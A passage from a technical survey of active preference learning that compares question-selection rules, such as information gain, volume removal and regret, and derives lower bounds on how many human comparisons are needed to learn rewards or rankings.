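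Uncertainty sampling asks the question whose answer is hardest to predict, so it uses only the first term. Houlsby and colleagues trace one version of it to regression problems with constant noise, where the second term is the same for every question and doesn't affect the choice. In comparisons, however, the noise depends on the margin. Uncertainty sampling gives a true tie the top score however often the system has already asked about it, because the answers never become more predictable. It did badly on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points at the boundary between two classes. It matched BALD on many real datasets, which Houlsby and colleagues take as a sign that those datasets contain little noise. Human comparisons are harder for uncertainty sampling because they are noisier. In the robot example, people choose the worse option in the near-tie 44% of the time.

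Query by committee draws several rewards from the posterior, has each vote for its preferred option, and asks the question with the most even vote. The votes don't measure how strongly each reward favors its option, so margins of ±0.1 and ±5 both produce an even split, although an answer to the second question carries about 500 times as much information. When every reward favors A, the method also scores the question as uninformative, even if the rewards differ in how strongly they favor it.

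Volume removal was the standard rule in robotics for some years. It scores a question by the volume, or probability mass, that an answer would remove from the current posterior. After answer y, the products P(θ)P(y | θ) sum to P(y) before rescaling, so the answer removes 1 − P(y). Averaged over both answers, the volume removed is 2p̄(1 − p̄), which is at most one half.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that a question with two identical options reaches this maximum. Either answer halves the weight of every reward, which looks like removing half the hypotheses, but rescaling the weights restores exactly the original distribution. Because 2p̄(1 − p̄) depends only on p̄, volume removal ranks pairs the same way as uncertainty sampling and has the same weakness.

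Bıyık and colleagues argue that volume removal worked in practice because the optimisation is difficult. Solvers that search over continuous trajectories get stuck at local optima, which can be more informative than the best-scoring question. Nearly identical options remain a problem. If a robot's preferred speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, volume removal would ask the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. The robot cannot predict the answer, but as *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) points out, the person is just as uncertain. Information gain gives identical options the lowest possible score and tends to avoid questions that people find hard, with the same order of computation as volume removal. The software library *APReL* (2021) implements volume removal, disagreement, information gain and regret, so a developer can switch between them.

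### When looking one step ahead is enough

All these rules are greedy, meaning that they pick the best next question without planning the ones after it. A full plan for 20 comparisons would need a question for each of about a million possible sequences of earlier answers, so almost nobody computes one.

The greedy rule is optimal in noisy twenty questions, an idealised game in which the player locates a target by asking whether it lies in any chosen region, and each answer is wrong with a fixed probability. *Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization* (2013) reports a result of Jedynak and colleagues that always splitting the posterior in half minimises the expected entropy after any number of questions. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (2017) extends the idea to preferences. If the system can fabricate options that produce the ideal split,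 every answer reduces the expected entropy by the same amount whatever came before, so no first question can make the second more informative.

Real comparisons break both conditions. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the error rate depends on the margin, and a fixed pool may contain no pair with the ideal split. The choice of entropy as the measure of uncertainty also matters. In *Unequal Error Protection Querying Policies for the Noisy 20 Questions Problem* (2016), bisection reduces squared error the most in a single step but is not necessarily the best policy over a fixed number of questions.

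Outside this game, proofs usually rely on adaptive submodularity, which Golovin and Krause (2010) introduced in *Adaptive Submodularity*. A score has this property if the expected gain from a question never rises as more answers come in. If, in addition, no question has a negative expected gain, the greedy rule achieves at least 1 − 1/e of what the best adaptive plan achieves with the same number of questions. This is the same guarantee as for greedy D-optimal sets.

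Information gain does not have this property in general. Suppose a respondent reads either French or German and prefers either long or short answers, with all four combinations equally likely. A system can ask about length in either language. The respondent answers truthfully if the question is in the language they read, and guesses otherwise. The system can also ask which language they read, but this question is confusingly worded and 85% of the answers to it are correct. The expected gain is 0.5 bits from a length question in either language and 0.39 bits from the language question. A greedy system therefore asks about length in one language and then the other, and gains 1 bit in total. A system that asks the language question first, and then asks about length in the language the respondent named, gains 0.85 bits from the second question and 1.24 bits in total.

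Bıyık and colleagues stated a guarantee for greedy information gain, but they derived it from ordinary submodularity, which concerns sets of questions chosen before any answers arrive. According to Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024), a later paper, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), noted that no guarantee is known for the adaptive rule. The 2019 stopping rule of Bıyık and colleagues subtracts a cost from each question's information gain and stops once every question has a negative net value. It has a similar gap, because their proof bounds the gain from a fixed list of later questions. At a cost of 0.55 bits per question, the rule would stop before asking the bilingual respondent anything, even though the two-question plan gains 1.24 bits for a cost of 1.10.

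Other scores have stronger guarantees. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) considers systems that only need to identify the true hypothesis's class, such as the set of rewards that lead to the same behaviour. When answers are noise-free, greedily halving the hypotheses takes at most ln(1/p) + 1 times as many questions as the best plan, where p is the smallest prior probability of any hypothesis. With 1,000 equally likely rewards, the factor is about 8. When answers are noisy, both greedy halving and greedily maximising information gain about the class can do badly. The bilingual example suggests that the second method can fail because a system that counts only information about length would score the language question at zero and never ask it first.

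The paper's remedy is an algorithm called EC². *Scalable Batch-Mode Deep Bayesian Active Learning via Equivalence Class Annealing* (2021) describes EC² as drawing an edge between every two hypotheses in different classes and weighting it by the product of their probabilities. An answer cuts an edge if it rules out at least one of the two hypotheses, and the system asks the question expected to cut the most weight. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, no answer rules out a reward. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) therefore replaces the cut with a score that allows for noise. The resulting method needs a near-optimal amount of testing when the tests are yes-or-no and their errors are independent.

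### Asking several questions at once

With batches, people wait less often for the system to update the posterior and search the pool. But choosing the questions with the highest individual scores often fills a batch with near-copies. Two copies of the ±2 question give 0.69 bits together, because the second adds only 0.21, while two equally good questions about unrelated parts of the reward give 0.95 bits.

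Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, start from 500,000 random pairs, keep the 200 with the highest scores, and reduce these to a batch of ten. They compare three ways of keeping the batch diverse:

- Medoid selection groups the 200 feature differences into ten clusters and takes the most central question of each.
- Boundary medoid selection does the same, but only with questions on the outer edge of the cloud of feature differences.
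- Successive elimination finds the two most similar questions, discards the less informative one, and repeats until ten are left.

They prove that successive elimination removes at least 1 − ε of the volume that the best adaptive strategy would remove, if it may ask b ln(1/ε) times as many questions, where b is the batch size. With ten questions per batch, the guarantee of 90% of that volume requires 23 times as many questions. The proof counts only the contribution of the best question in each batch, so the guarantee holds equally for simply taking the ten questions with the top scores and is no evidence that diverse batches are better. It also measures performance by volume removed, which is highest when the options are identical.

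A determinantal point process favors batches of questions that are both informative and different from one another. It selects a batch with probability proportional to the determinant of a matrix built from the questions' scores and similarities. For two questions with scores a and b and similarity s, the determinant is a²b²(1 − s²), so near-copies almost never appear together. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) replace volume removal with mutual information and report that the determinantal point process performed best among their batch algorithms. They warn that larger batches need more questions in total, because later questions in a batch cannot use the answers to earlier ones.

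### Information about behaviour

Selecting questions by expected information gain counts every bit of information about the reward equally, whether or not it affects what the system does. In the cup-carrying robot example, suppose the weight for keeping the cup upright could be +2 or −2, and the weight for the shorter path could be +0.25 or −0.25. A question whose options differ by one unit in the first feature has a margin of ±2, as does one whose options differ by eight units in the second, so both have an expected information gain of 0.47 bits. But if the robot later chooses between options that differ by one unit in one of these features, having the wrong sign for the first weight loses 2 units of reward, while having the wrong sign for the second loses only 0.25.

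Houlsby and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They divide the unknowns into parameters of interest and nuisance parameters, and average the predictions over the nuisance parameters before computing the second entropy. The system then asks no questions solely to learn, say, the respondent's rationality coefficient. However, the designer has to know in advance which parameters matter.

Ellis and colleagues describe three situations in which choosing questions by information gain wastes questions. Many different reward weights may lead to the same best trajectory. Some weights may affect only a few of the trajectories the system has to compare. And the system may learn the reward in one setting, such as a simulator, and use it in another, such as a real robot.

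An earlier rule by Wilde, Kulić and Smith, which Ellis and colleagues also explain, uses regret. It searches for two plausible rewards A and B, with best trajectories ξ_A and ξ_B, that maximise

P(A)P(B)[R_A(ξ_A) − R_A(ξ_B) + R_B(ξ_B) − R_B(ξ_A)].

The bracket is the reward lost by acting on B when A is true, plus the loss in the opposite case. The person compares ξ_A with ξ_B, so each question is about a mistake that is likely and would lose a lot of reward. The search has to find the best trajectory for any reward, which is a hard planning problem in many robotics tasks.

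Ellis and colleagues' own rule lets the designer choose a function f(w, w′) that measures how well two rewards agree in the respects that matter. The ideal question would maximise the agreement between the learned reward and the true one. Since the true reward is unknown, they maximise the expected agreement between two rewards drawn at random from the posterior after the answer. Bayes' rule reduces this to

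Σ_y E[P(y | w)P(y | w′)f(w, w′)] / P(y),

where the expectation is over pairs from the current posterior, so the system only has to sample once per question. In the cup example, let f be minus the reward lost when the robot acts on w′ and w is true. Two random draws disagree about the first sign half the time, for an expected loss of 1. After the answer they disagree 21% of the time, for a loss of 0.42. The question about the second sign reduces the loss from 0.125 to 0.05, so the rule values it at an eighth as much.

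Ellis and colleagues tried three measures for f: how well each reward predicts the choices made under the other, a published distance between reward functions called EPIC, and whether the rewards rank a set of trajectories similarly. Information gain is the special case in which f is the logarithm of the posterior probability of w. In simulations where the reward had to transfer to a new setting, all the versions they tested beat information gain. But matching f to the goal did not always work best. On a task with Reddit comments, the measure based on predicted choices did better than the ranking measure even when judged by ranking. Ellis and colleagues suspect that the greedy approximation caused this. The 1 − 1/e guarantee covers their rule only if the expected agreement is adaptively submodular, which they do not show for any of the three measures.

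### Posteriors for neural reward models

Standard sampling methods can draw from the posterior for a linear reward with a dozen weights. A neural reward model has too many parameters for these methods, so developers use substitutes. The simplest is an ensemble of networks, such as the reward predictors Christiano and colleagues trained, whose predictions serve as samples. Dropout needs only one network, because it switches off random units on each pass and uses the resulting variation in the output. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) uses either method to estimate both disagreement and information gain. When predictions differ only slightly, information gain is roughly their variance divided by 2p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the mean predicted probability. The same variance therefore gives nearly three times as much information gain when p̄ is 0.9 as when it is 0.5, whereas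 a rule based on variance alone would give both questions the same score.

An ensemble can miss uncertainty when all its networks have learned the same mistake from the same data. Their predictions agree, so the estimated information gain is near zero and the system never asks the question that would expose the mistake.

Last-layer methods freeze the network's internal representation and treat only the final linear layer as uncertain. This restores the linear model, with a Gaussian posterior whose covariance comes from the information matrix. Each candidate pair then has a margin with mean μ and variance σ². For a response model with the cumulative normal curve Φ in place of the logistic link, Houlsby and colleagues derived a close approximation to the information gain of any pair with a Gaussian margin:

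h(Φ(μ/√(σ² + 1))) − C/√(σ² + C²) × exp(−μ²/(2(σ² + C²))), where C = √(π ln 2/2) ≈ 1.04.

They developed it for Gaussian processes, flexible models that place a distribution over whole functions, and measured on a medical dataset how much information each shortcut lost. The formula itself lost about 0.2% of the attainable gain. Approximating the posterior with a Gaussian lost far more, about 7% with expectation propagation, an iterative fitting method, and about 41% with the Laplace approximation, which takes less computation and fits a Gaussian around the single most probable solution. One small dataset is weak evidence about language models, but Laplace fits are common for last layers, and a loss this large is a reason to check them.

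A last-layer posterior also leaves out uncertainty about the representation. Subspace methods can capture some of it because they let the whole network vary, but only along a few chosen directions in parameter space.

### Learning the belief model from other people

Systems usually start with an uninformative prior for a new user, so they waste their first questions on facts that other users' answers could have suggested. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) learn the prior from other users' complete preference profiles. Their system, CAPE, can ask five questions to find out how a user wants a problem explained. It chooses from 15 criteria, such as humour or formal definitions, and a typical user cares about two to four of them. A small regression model with about 12,000 parameters learns which preferences go together. For example,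 if a user strongly rejects a conversational tone, the model raises its estimate that the user wants formal definitions, and CAPE asks about those next. After five answers, it predicts the whole profile, including criteria it never asked about.

CAPE chooses questions either by information gain about a hidden summary of the user or by uncertainty sampling, which does not account for what one preference reveals about the others. For each task, Bose and colleagues used whichever method did better on validation data, so their main results do not isolate the benefit of information gain.

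The alternative is to train a language model by reinforcement learning to ask good questions. The model must then learn both the correlations and the questioning strategy from one score at the end of each conversation. Bose and colleagues argue, under simplifying assumptions, that the amount of training data this requires grows exponentially with the number of questions, while the amount needed to learn correlations from complete profiles does not depend on that number. The 8-billion-parameter model they trained by reinforcement learning followed fixed routines. On mathematics problems, it never changed its next question in response to an answer, whereas CAPE did so 39% of the time.

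On a scale where 0 is a generic response and 100 is a response written with full knowledge of the user's preferences, CAPE scored 77 to 87 across four tasks and the trained model 55 to 76. Assuming the average user's preferences without asking anything scored 72 to 82, so CAPE's five questions added only four to six points. Adaptively chosen questions closed 24% of the remaining gap to 100 and random questions closed 21%, so adaptive selection needed about one fewer question per user. All the users were simulated and answered more consistently than real people would. Most of CAPE's performance comes from the learned correlations, which help random questions almost as much as carefully chosen ones.

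## The fewest questions any method can need

Choosing questions adaptively saved CAPE only about one question per user. Such a comparison can't show whether a better rule would have saved more. For that we need a lower bound, which is a number of answers that every method requires, whichever questions it asks.

### Counting the possible rankings

Suppose a system has to learn how someone would rank ten items, and the person never makes a mistake. There are 10! = 3,628,800 possible rankings, and k two-way answers can distinguish at most 2ᵏ of them, so any method needs at least 22 of the 45 possible comparisons to guarantee finding the right one. Equivalently, each answer carries at most one bit, and identifying one ranking takes log₂ 3,628,800 ≈ 21.8 bits. Sorting gets close to this bound. Inserting the items one at a time, using binary search to place each, never takes more than 25 questions.

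For n items the bound grows like n log₂ n, but it falls sharply if only some rankings can occur. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) assumes that each item is a known point in d-dimensional space and that people prefer items closer to an ideal point, which the system has to find. Linear rewards are a special case. Each comparison has a boundary halfway between its two items, and the answer shows which side the ideal point is on. Together the boundaries divide the space into cells, one for each possible ranking.

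The number of cells is Q(n, d) = Q(n − 1, d) + (n − 1)Q(n − 1, d − 1). Adding the nth item creates n − 1 new boundaries. The existing boundaries divide each new one into Q(n − 1, d − 1) pieces, and each piece splits a cell in two. The table uses this formula.

| Items | Structure | Possible rankings | Fewest questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 3,628,800 | 22 |
| 10 | points on a plane | 916 | 10 |
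| 10 | points on a line | 46 | 6 |
| 100 | none | about 10¹⁵⁸ | 525 |
| 100 | points on a plane | 12,092,026 | 24 |
| 100 | points on a line | 4,951 | 13 |

For large n, the bound is about 2d log₂ n. Jamieson and Nowak come within a constant factor of it with a simple algorithm that adds the items in random order and asks about a pair only if the earlier answers don't already imply the result. When k items are in place, the algorithm has to ask about each of the k comparisons with a new item with a probability of order d/k². Each new item therefore needs around d/k questions, and the total is of order d log n. This is an average over all rankings, because even on a plane some arrangements require n − 1 questions. In simulations with 100 items and up to 100 dimensions, the algorithm never used more than twice the lower bound.

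Choosing questions at random requires far more of them. To identify a cell, the system has to ask about every boundary that encloses it, and there are at least d of these. If it asks a random fraction f of all pairs, its probability of success is at most about fᵈ. For 100 items on a plane, a 50% chance of finding the ranking requires about 3,500 of the 4,950 comparisons.

The gap is this large because the goal is the exact ranking. Jamieson and Nowak also prove that if a system correctly ranks m randomly chosen items, any ranking of all the items that is consistent with that order puts only a fraction of order d/m² of all pairs in the wrong order. A fixed design could ask about all m(m − 1)/2 pairs among the chosen items, so its error is at most of order d divided by the number of questions. Halving this bound takes twice as many questions with the fixed design, but only order d more with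 the adaptive algorithm.

### Respondents who make mistakes

If the person gives the wrong answer with probability p, independently each time, each answer carries at most 1 − h(p) bits, where h is the entropy function from the formula for information gain. Information theorists call this limit the capacity of a noisy channel. The limit is 0.19 bits for an error rate of 25%, and 0.011 bits for the 44% error rate of the near-tie in the cup example, so learning one bit about that pair takes about 90 answers.

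Fano's inequality turns capacity into a number of questions. Suppose M possibilities are equally likely and a method has to find the right one with a failure probability of at most δ. Once the method has made its guess, what remains uncertain is whether the guess is right, which is at most one bit, and which possibility is right if it isn't, which adds at most δ log₂ M bits. The answers must have supplied the rest, so

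n(1 − h(p)) ≥ (1 − δ) log₂ M − 1.

The inequality also holds for adaptive methods, because no answer can add more information than the capacity, whatever came before it. For ten items, 25% errors and a 5% chance of failure, the right-hand side is 19.7 bits. The capacity is 0.189 bits per answer, so any method needs at least 105 answers, compared with 22 from an error-free respondent. If the items lie on a plane, the bound is 45.

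Methods with simple guarantees need many more answers than Fano's lower bound. Jamieson and Nowak ask each question several times and take the majority vote. With ten items and 25% errors, their formula requires 58 votes per question for a 95% chance that the whole ranking is right. In general, their method uses on the order of d log² n/(1 − 2p)² answers. When p is close to one half, Fano's bound grows like d log n/(1 − 2p)², so the two differ by a factor of log n.

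These calculations assume the same error rate for every pair, whereas the change-of-measure bounds of the next section take the actual margins into account.

### Minimax bounds for linear rewards

A linear reward has infinitely many possible weights, so the aim is to estimate them with small error instead of identifying them exactly. A minimax lower bound is the error that even the best method cannot avoid on the hardest problem in a class. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) proves such a bound for language-model comparisons and shows that a fixed design nearly achieves it.

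Each prompt in this setting has several candidate responses. The reward is linear in known features, and the feature vectors and the reward weights all have length at most 1, so no margin between two responses exceeds 2. Answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. After T comparisons, the system picks a response for every prompt, and its regret is the reward it loses on the prompt where it does worst.

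Scheid and colleagues compute an approximately G-optimal design with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, ignoring the logistic weights, and fit the reward once all the answers are in. The expected regret of this method is at most of order d/√T, up to a logarithmic factor. They also prove that for any algorithm there is a pool of responses and a reward on which the regret is at least

d e⁻⁵/(4√T),

provided that d ≥ 16 and T ≥ d².

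If regret is of order d/√T, reaching an error of ε takes order d²/ε² answers. Halving the error or doubling the number of features therefore quadruples the number of answers needed.

A simple case shows where this rate comes from. Suppose a prompt has one response for every combination of d features, each equal to +1/√d or −1/√d. Two responses differ by at most 2/√d in any one feature, so T answers give information of order T/d about that feature's weight. A weight smaller than about √(d/T) is therefore hard to tell from zero. If all d weights are about that size, the system gets a sizeable share of their signs wrong. Each wrong sign lowers the reward by about √(d/T)/√d = 1/√T, for a total loss of order d/√T. The condition T ≥ d² keeps the length of the weight vector, which is d/√T, at or below 1.

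The two bounds shrink at the same rate as answers accumulate, but they give very different estimates of how many answers a developer needs. With 16 features, regret can never exceed 2, and the upper bound falls below 2 only after nearly a million answers. At a million answers, the lower bound is about 0.00003.

The lower bound still limits what better selection can achieve. A fixed design already has the best possible worst-case rate, so adaptive questions can improve on it by at most constant and logarithmic factors. The bound also helps with a question about Dope that Mukherjee and colleagues left open. A system picks the wrong response only if it misjudges the margin by at least the reward it loses, so the lower bound on regret also applies to the largest prediction error. Dope's guarantee for pairs therefore has the best possible order.

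All this requires access to the whole pool in advance. Scheid and colleagues show that if an adversary chooses the prompts and reveals them one at a time, the regret of any algorithm can stay above a constant forever, because the system may never get the chance to ask for the informative comparisons.

### What uniform sampling can miss

Most developers draw prompts uniformly at random. Das et al. use an example with only two features to prove that a system trained this way can be badly wrong on some prompt.

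There are N prompts with two responses each, a and a′. For N − 1 of them, the feature difference between a and a′ is (1, 0). For the remaining prompt it is (−1/2, √3/2). The true weights are α(1/2, √3/2), so a is better on every prompt, by a margin of α/2. Now draw T prompts at random, with T much smaller than N. Two things probably happen:

- The sample misses the odd prompt, with probability (1 − 1/N)ᵀ.
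- The respondent prefers a every time. Das et al. set α = 2 log(N − 1), which makes each answer correct with probability 1 − 1/N.

These events occur together with probability at least 1 − 2T/N. When they do, the maximum-likelihood weights, with their length capped at the true value, are (α, 0). These weights rank the responses correctly on the N − 1 ordinary prompts but give the odd prompt a margin of −α/2, so the system picks the worse response there. With 10,000 prompts and 100 answers, this happens at least 98% of the time, and the system loses 9.2 units of reward on that prompt.

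The example depends on judging the system by its worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the loss is less than 0.001, so a developer who cares about typical performance would hardly notice it.

Das et al. contrast this with their active method, whose regret falls like 1/√T. But their bound also contains √κ, and κ, the reciprocal of the smallest possible logistic weight, is about N² here. For 100 answers the bound is in the thousands, so it does not prove that the active method does better in this example. A direct check does prove this. Their rule selects both kinds of prompt within two questions, because an answer about one leaves the other direction uncertain. If both answers are correct, the fitted weights equal the true ones. A fixed D-optimal design would also split its questions between the two kinds of prompt. In this example, uniform sampling lacks coverage, which a system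 can get without adapting to any answers.

### When adaptive questions help

How much adaptive questions help depends mainly on how the error rate behaves near the point where a person's preference switches. Suppose the robot can keep the cup upright only by taking a path that is x units longer. With the weights from the running example, the margin in favour of the upright cup is 2 − 0.25x, so the person switches at x = 8. The system is not given this switch point, and its questions can use any x from 0 to 16.

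If the person never errs, bisection locates the switch point to within a thousandth of the range in ten questions, while a fixed design needs about a thousand evenly spaced ones. Adaptive questions keep this advantage under bounded noise, also called Massart noise, where the chance of a correct answer exceeds one half by some minimum amount even right next to the switch point. The system can then still bisect by repeating each question a limited number of times.

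People tend to find it harder to choose as they get closer to the switch point. Under the Tsybakov noise condition, the chance of a correct answer at a distance t from the switch point is roughly 1/2 + ctˢ, where c is a constant and a larger s means a wider zone of near-guesses. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2020) credits Castro and Nowak with early algorithms for locating a threshold on a line under both kinds of noise, and extends the noise conditions to comparisons.

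A rough calculation gives the rates. To locate the switch point with error ε, a method has to distinguish a probability of 1/2 + cεˢ from 1/2, which takes order 1/ε²ˢ answers close to the switch point. An adaptive method can ask most of its questions there. Only a fraction ε of evenly spread questions fall that close, so a fixed design needs order 1/ε²ˢ⁺¹ questions. For s = 1 and an error of 1%, the fixed design needs about a hundred times as many questions.

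Under the Bradley–Terry model, s is 1, but the advantage of adapting the questions nearly disappears. The rough calculation assumed that answers far from the switch point don't help locate it. But if the log-odds are known to form a straight line in x, the system can calculate where the line crosses zero from how often the person chooses the upright cup at x = 0 and at x = 16. Locating the switch point with a standard error of 1% of the range takes about 6,000 answers split between those two ends. Asking every question at the switch point, which would require knowing where it is, takes about 2,500, so even perfect adaptation reduces the number of questions by a factor of only 2.4.

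*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) finds the same dependence on the noise model in higher dimensions. Its utility functions have m nonnegative weights that sum to one. A passive learner does not choose the pairs it receives. If one option in every pair is better on all m features, a person who never errs always picks that option whatever the weights are, so the learner cannot recover the weights from any number of answers.

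An active learner can construct its own options and run a binary search along each dimension. It needs order m log(√m/ε) questions to find the weights within a distance ε. With ten features and an error of 0.01, the formula in the proof gives about 65 questions. Controlling the pairs makes learning possible, and choosing each pair based on earlier answers reduces the number of questions from order 1/ε to order log(1/ε).

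Bradley–Terry noise removes most of the difference between passive and active learning. If the better option wins 88% of the time, its margin must be 2, so even one-sided pairs now provide information about the weights. Ge and colleagues point out that structured noise can therefore make learning easier. Given well-spread pairs, a passive learner needs order m/ε² answers. Their active method, however, now has to repeat its questions and take majority votes. With ten features and an error of 0.01, people answer the hardest comparisons correctly with a probability of only 0.5008. The number of repetitions grows with the inverse square of that probability's distance from one half, and here the inverse square is about 1.4 million. The method loses its logarithmic dependence on ε, and the majority votes discard the information in how often each option won.

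If a developer doesn't trust any particular noise model, adaptive questions can still bring the error down to the noise level quickly, but further progress is slow. *Active Learning Using Smooth Relative Regret Approximations with Applications* (Ailon, Begleiter and Ezra, 2011) summarises the best general results in its introduction. Let ν be the share of answers that even the best available rule gets wrong, and μ the additional error that the developer will accept. While μ is about as large as ν or larger, the number of answers needed grows only like log(1/μ). For smaller μ, it grows like ν²/μ². If the best rule gets 10% wrong, coming within 1 percentage point of it takes on the order of 100 times some base number of answers, and coming within 0.1 percentage points takes on the order of 10,000 times that number.

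Adaptive questions help greatly in ranking items with no feature structure, even without a model of the noise. In *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences* (Ailon, 2018), each pair of n items has one fixed answer, but the answers can contradict each other, so someone may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The algorithm finds a ranking that violates at most 1 + ε times the minimum possible number of answers. It uses n times a power of log n and log(1/ε) answers, out of roughly n²/2 pairs.

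The algorithm starts with a rough sort, then uses further answers to improve it and divide the items into ordered blocks. The order between blocks is clear. Within the large blocks, the answers conflict so much that every ranking violates many of them, so a small relative error still allows many mistakes and a random sample is accurate enough. Uniform sampling over all pairs has no such guarantee. If the best ranking violates very few answers, the sampling error is much larger than the differences between good rankings, and uniform sampling may need answers for nearly every pair.

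### When repeating a question gives the same answer

Majority votes only work if the mistakes in different votes are independent. Jamieson and Nowak regard this as natural when a different person casts each vote. For a single respondent, however, they consider persistent errors, where asking again gets the same answer, right or wrong. Hopkins and colleagues also assume persistent answers and call this realistic for a human expert. Both papers assume persistence without measuring how often people repeat their answers.

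Exact ranking can be impossible when repeating a question only repeats its answer. With ten items, the system can collect at most 45 different answers. At an error rate of 25%, these carry at most 45 × 0.189 = 8.5 bits, less than the 19.7 bits required by Fano's inequality. No method can then find the right ranking more than 44% of the time, however many questions it asks. For example, two rankings that differ only in the order of two neighbouring items predict different answers to only one question, and the answer to that question is wrong a quarter of the time.

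Real respondents probably fall somewhere in between. If repeated answers to the same question have a correlation of ρ, then R repetitions give as much information as R/(1 + (R − 1)ρ) independent answers. At ρ = 0.2, ten repetitions give as much information as 3.6 independent answers, and no number of repetitions gives more than five would.

The lower bounds remain valid under persistent errors, because persistence can only make repeated answers less informative, but the methods that nearly reached those bounds may stop working. An optimal design often spends its whole budget on a few questions, and the design of Scheid and colleagues repeats each chosen pair according to its share. In the cup example, 100 answers to two questions from a fully persistent person give no more information than two answers. If a large pool contains many pairs with similar feature differences, the system can avoid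 this problem by asking each pair once, so that independent errors in different pairs cancel out. Spreading the repeats over several people also helps if they share the same preferences. Ailon's guarantee is unaffected, because each pair has a fixed answer from the start and the goal is to agree with those answers.

Jamieson and Nowak replace repetition with indirect evidence. To decide between items i and j, the system picks other items k that probably lie between them and asks about i and k and about k and j. If the two answers together imply an order for i and j, k counts as a vote for that order. If i and j are so close in the ranking that too few items lie between them, the algorithm skips one of the two. This produces an approximate ranking with about as many questions as when errors are independent. The share of misordered pairs is of order d log n/((1 − 2p)²n). The guarantee holds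 only with some constant probability, which the system can raise by starting again with the items in a different order.

They tried this on human judgements of how similar 100 audio signals sound, placing the signals in two or three dimensions. In two dimensions, the algorithm asked for 14.5% of the comparisons, and its rankings disagreed with 31% of the human answers. A ranking taken directly from the signals' positions disagreed with 23%. However, those positions came from the full set of similarity judgements, so the experiment relied on far more than 14.5% of the answers.

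In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) go further and treat every answer as correct. Their system, UserAlign, generates 20 text responses or 40 images for a user's request and looks for the one the user likes best. In each round, it asks the user to compare the best response under the current estimate with the response that some still-plausible weights rate furthest above it. It then discards all weights that predicted the opposite answer. It stops when no plausible weights rate any response above the current best by more than a set amount.

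The assumption makes UserAlign fast. A variant that allows for Bradley–Terry noise discards weights only when they fit the answers clearly worse than the best estimate. Pădurean and colleagues prove that this variant finds a nearly best response with high probability, but their bound on the number of questions it needs is very loose. For 20 responses, 64 features, margins of up to 3 and a tolerance of 0.5, the bound's main term alone is about 21 million questions. UserAlign lacks this guarantee because a single wrong answer can eliminate the true weights. If contradictory answers eliminate all the weights, UserAlign uses the maximum-likelihood estimate instead.

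Pădurean and colleagues justify the assumption by the fact that their sessions are short and concern one task, so they expect users to have clear and stable preferences. They tested UserAlign with 960 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Some participants played an assigned persona, while others followed their own taste. After a fixed number of comparisons, participants judged the selected response against the model's default one. The control method used random pairs for the comparisons and chose the best response under a Bradley–Terry fit.

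| Task and comparisons | Whose preferences | UserAlign's win rate | Random pairs' win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food advice, 10 | persona | 89% | 78% |
| Food advice, 10 | own | 86% | 77% |
| Images, 20 | persona | 90% | 82% |
| Images, 20 | own | 82% | 79% |

Each figure comes from 120 sessions and has a standard error of about three to four percentage points, so the difference in the last row could easily be due to chance. The human test did not include the noise-tolerant variant, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from treating answers as correct and how much from choosing better pairs. The test also favours treating answers as correct, because the same person answered the questions and judged the result minutes later. If someone keeps picking the same option within a session, the system can please them by following that choice, even if they would choose differently after more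 thought.

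## Lower bounds for a particular problem and the designs that approach them

The worst-case rate for linear rewards, d/√T, is for the reward that is hardest to learn from T answers, whose weights are just too small for that many answers to determine their signs. The hardest reward has smaller weights as T grows, but the margins in a real dataset don't depend on T.

Two datasets with the same features have the same worst-case bound, but they can need very different numbers of answers. In the cup example, the weights are 2 and 0.25, and it takes about 270 answers before both margins are two standard errors from zero. If both weights were 2, about 19 answers would be enough. An instance-dependent bound reflects this difference because it uses the actual margins.

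### Ruling out the rewards that reverse a preference

Suppose a method orders every pair correctly with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the true reward is. Let θ be the true weights, and let θ′ be other weights that reverse at least one pair. If the answers looked much the same under θ and θ′, the method would often give the same ordering in both cases, and that ordering would be wrong in at least one of them. The method therefore has to collect enough evidence against every such θ′.

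The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much evidence one answer provides. If the respondent chooses the first option with probability p under θ and p′ under θ′, it equals

KL(p‖p′) = p ln(p/p′) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p′)).

This is the average log-likelihood ratio in favour of θ when θ is true. It is zero if both rewards predict the same answers, and it adds up across questions.

Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, turned this idea into a general inequality, now known as the transportation lemma. They were studying bandit problems, in which a player samples from several unknown distributions to find those with the highest means. For comparisons, let Nᵢ be the number of times the method asks question i. Then for every θ′ that reverses a pair,

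Σᵢ E[Nᵢ] KL(pᵢ‖pᵢ′) ≥ ln(1/(2.4δ)).

The left-hand side is the expected total evidence. The bound comes from reducing all the answers to a single fact, whether the method ends up with θ's order for the reversed pair. This happens with probability at least 1 − δ under θ and at most δ under θ′, so this fact alone provides expected evidence of at least ln(1/(2.4δ)) for distinguishing θ from θ′. The full set of answers must provide at least as much, because summarising data can't create evidence. The argument holds for any rule for choosing questions and any rule for stopping.

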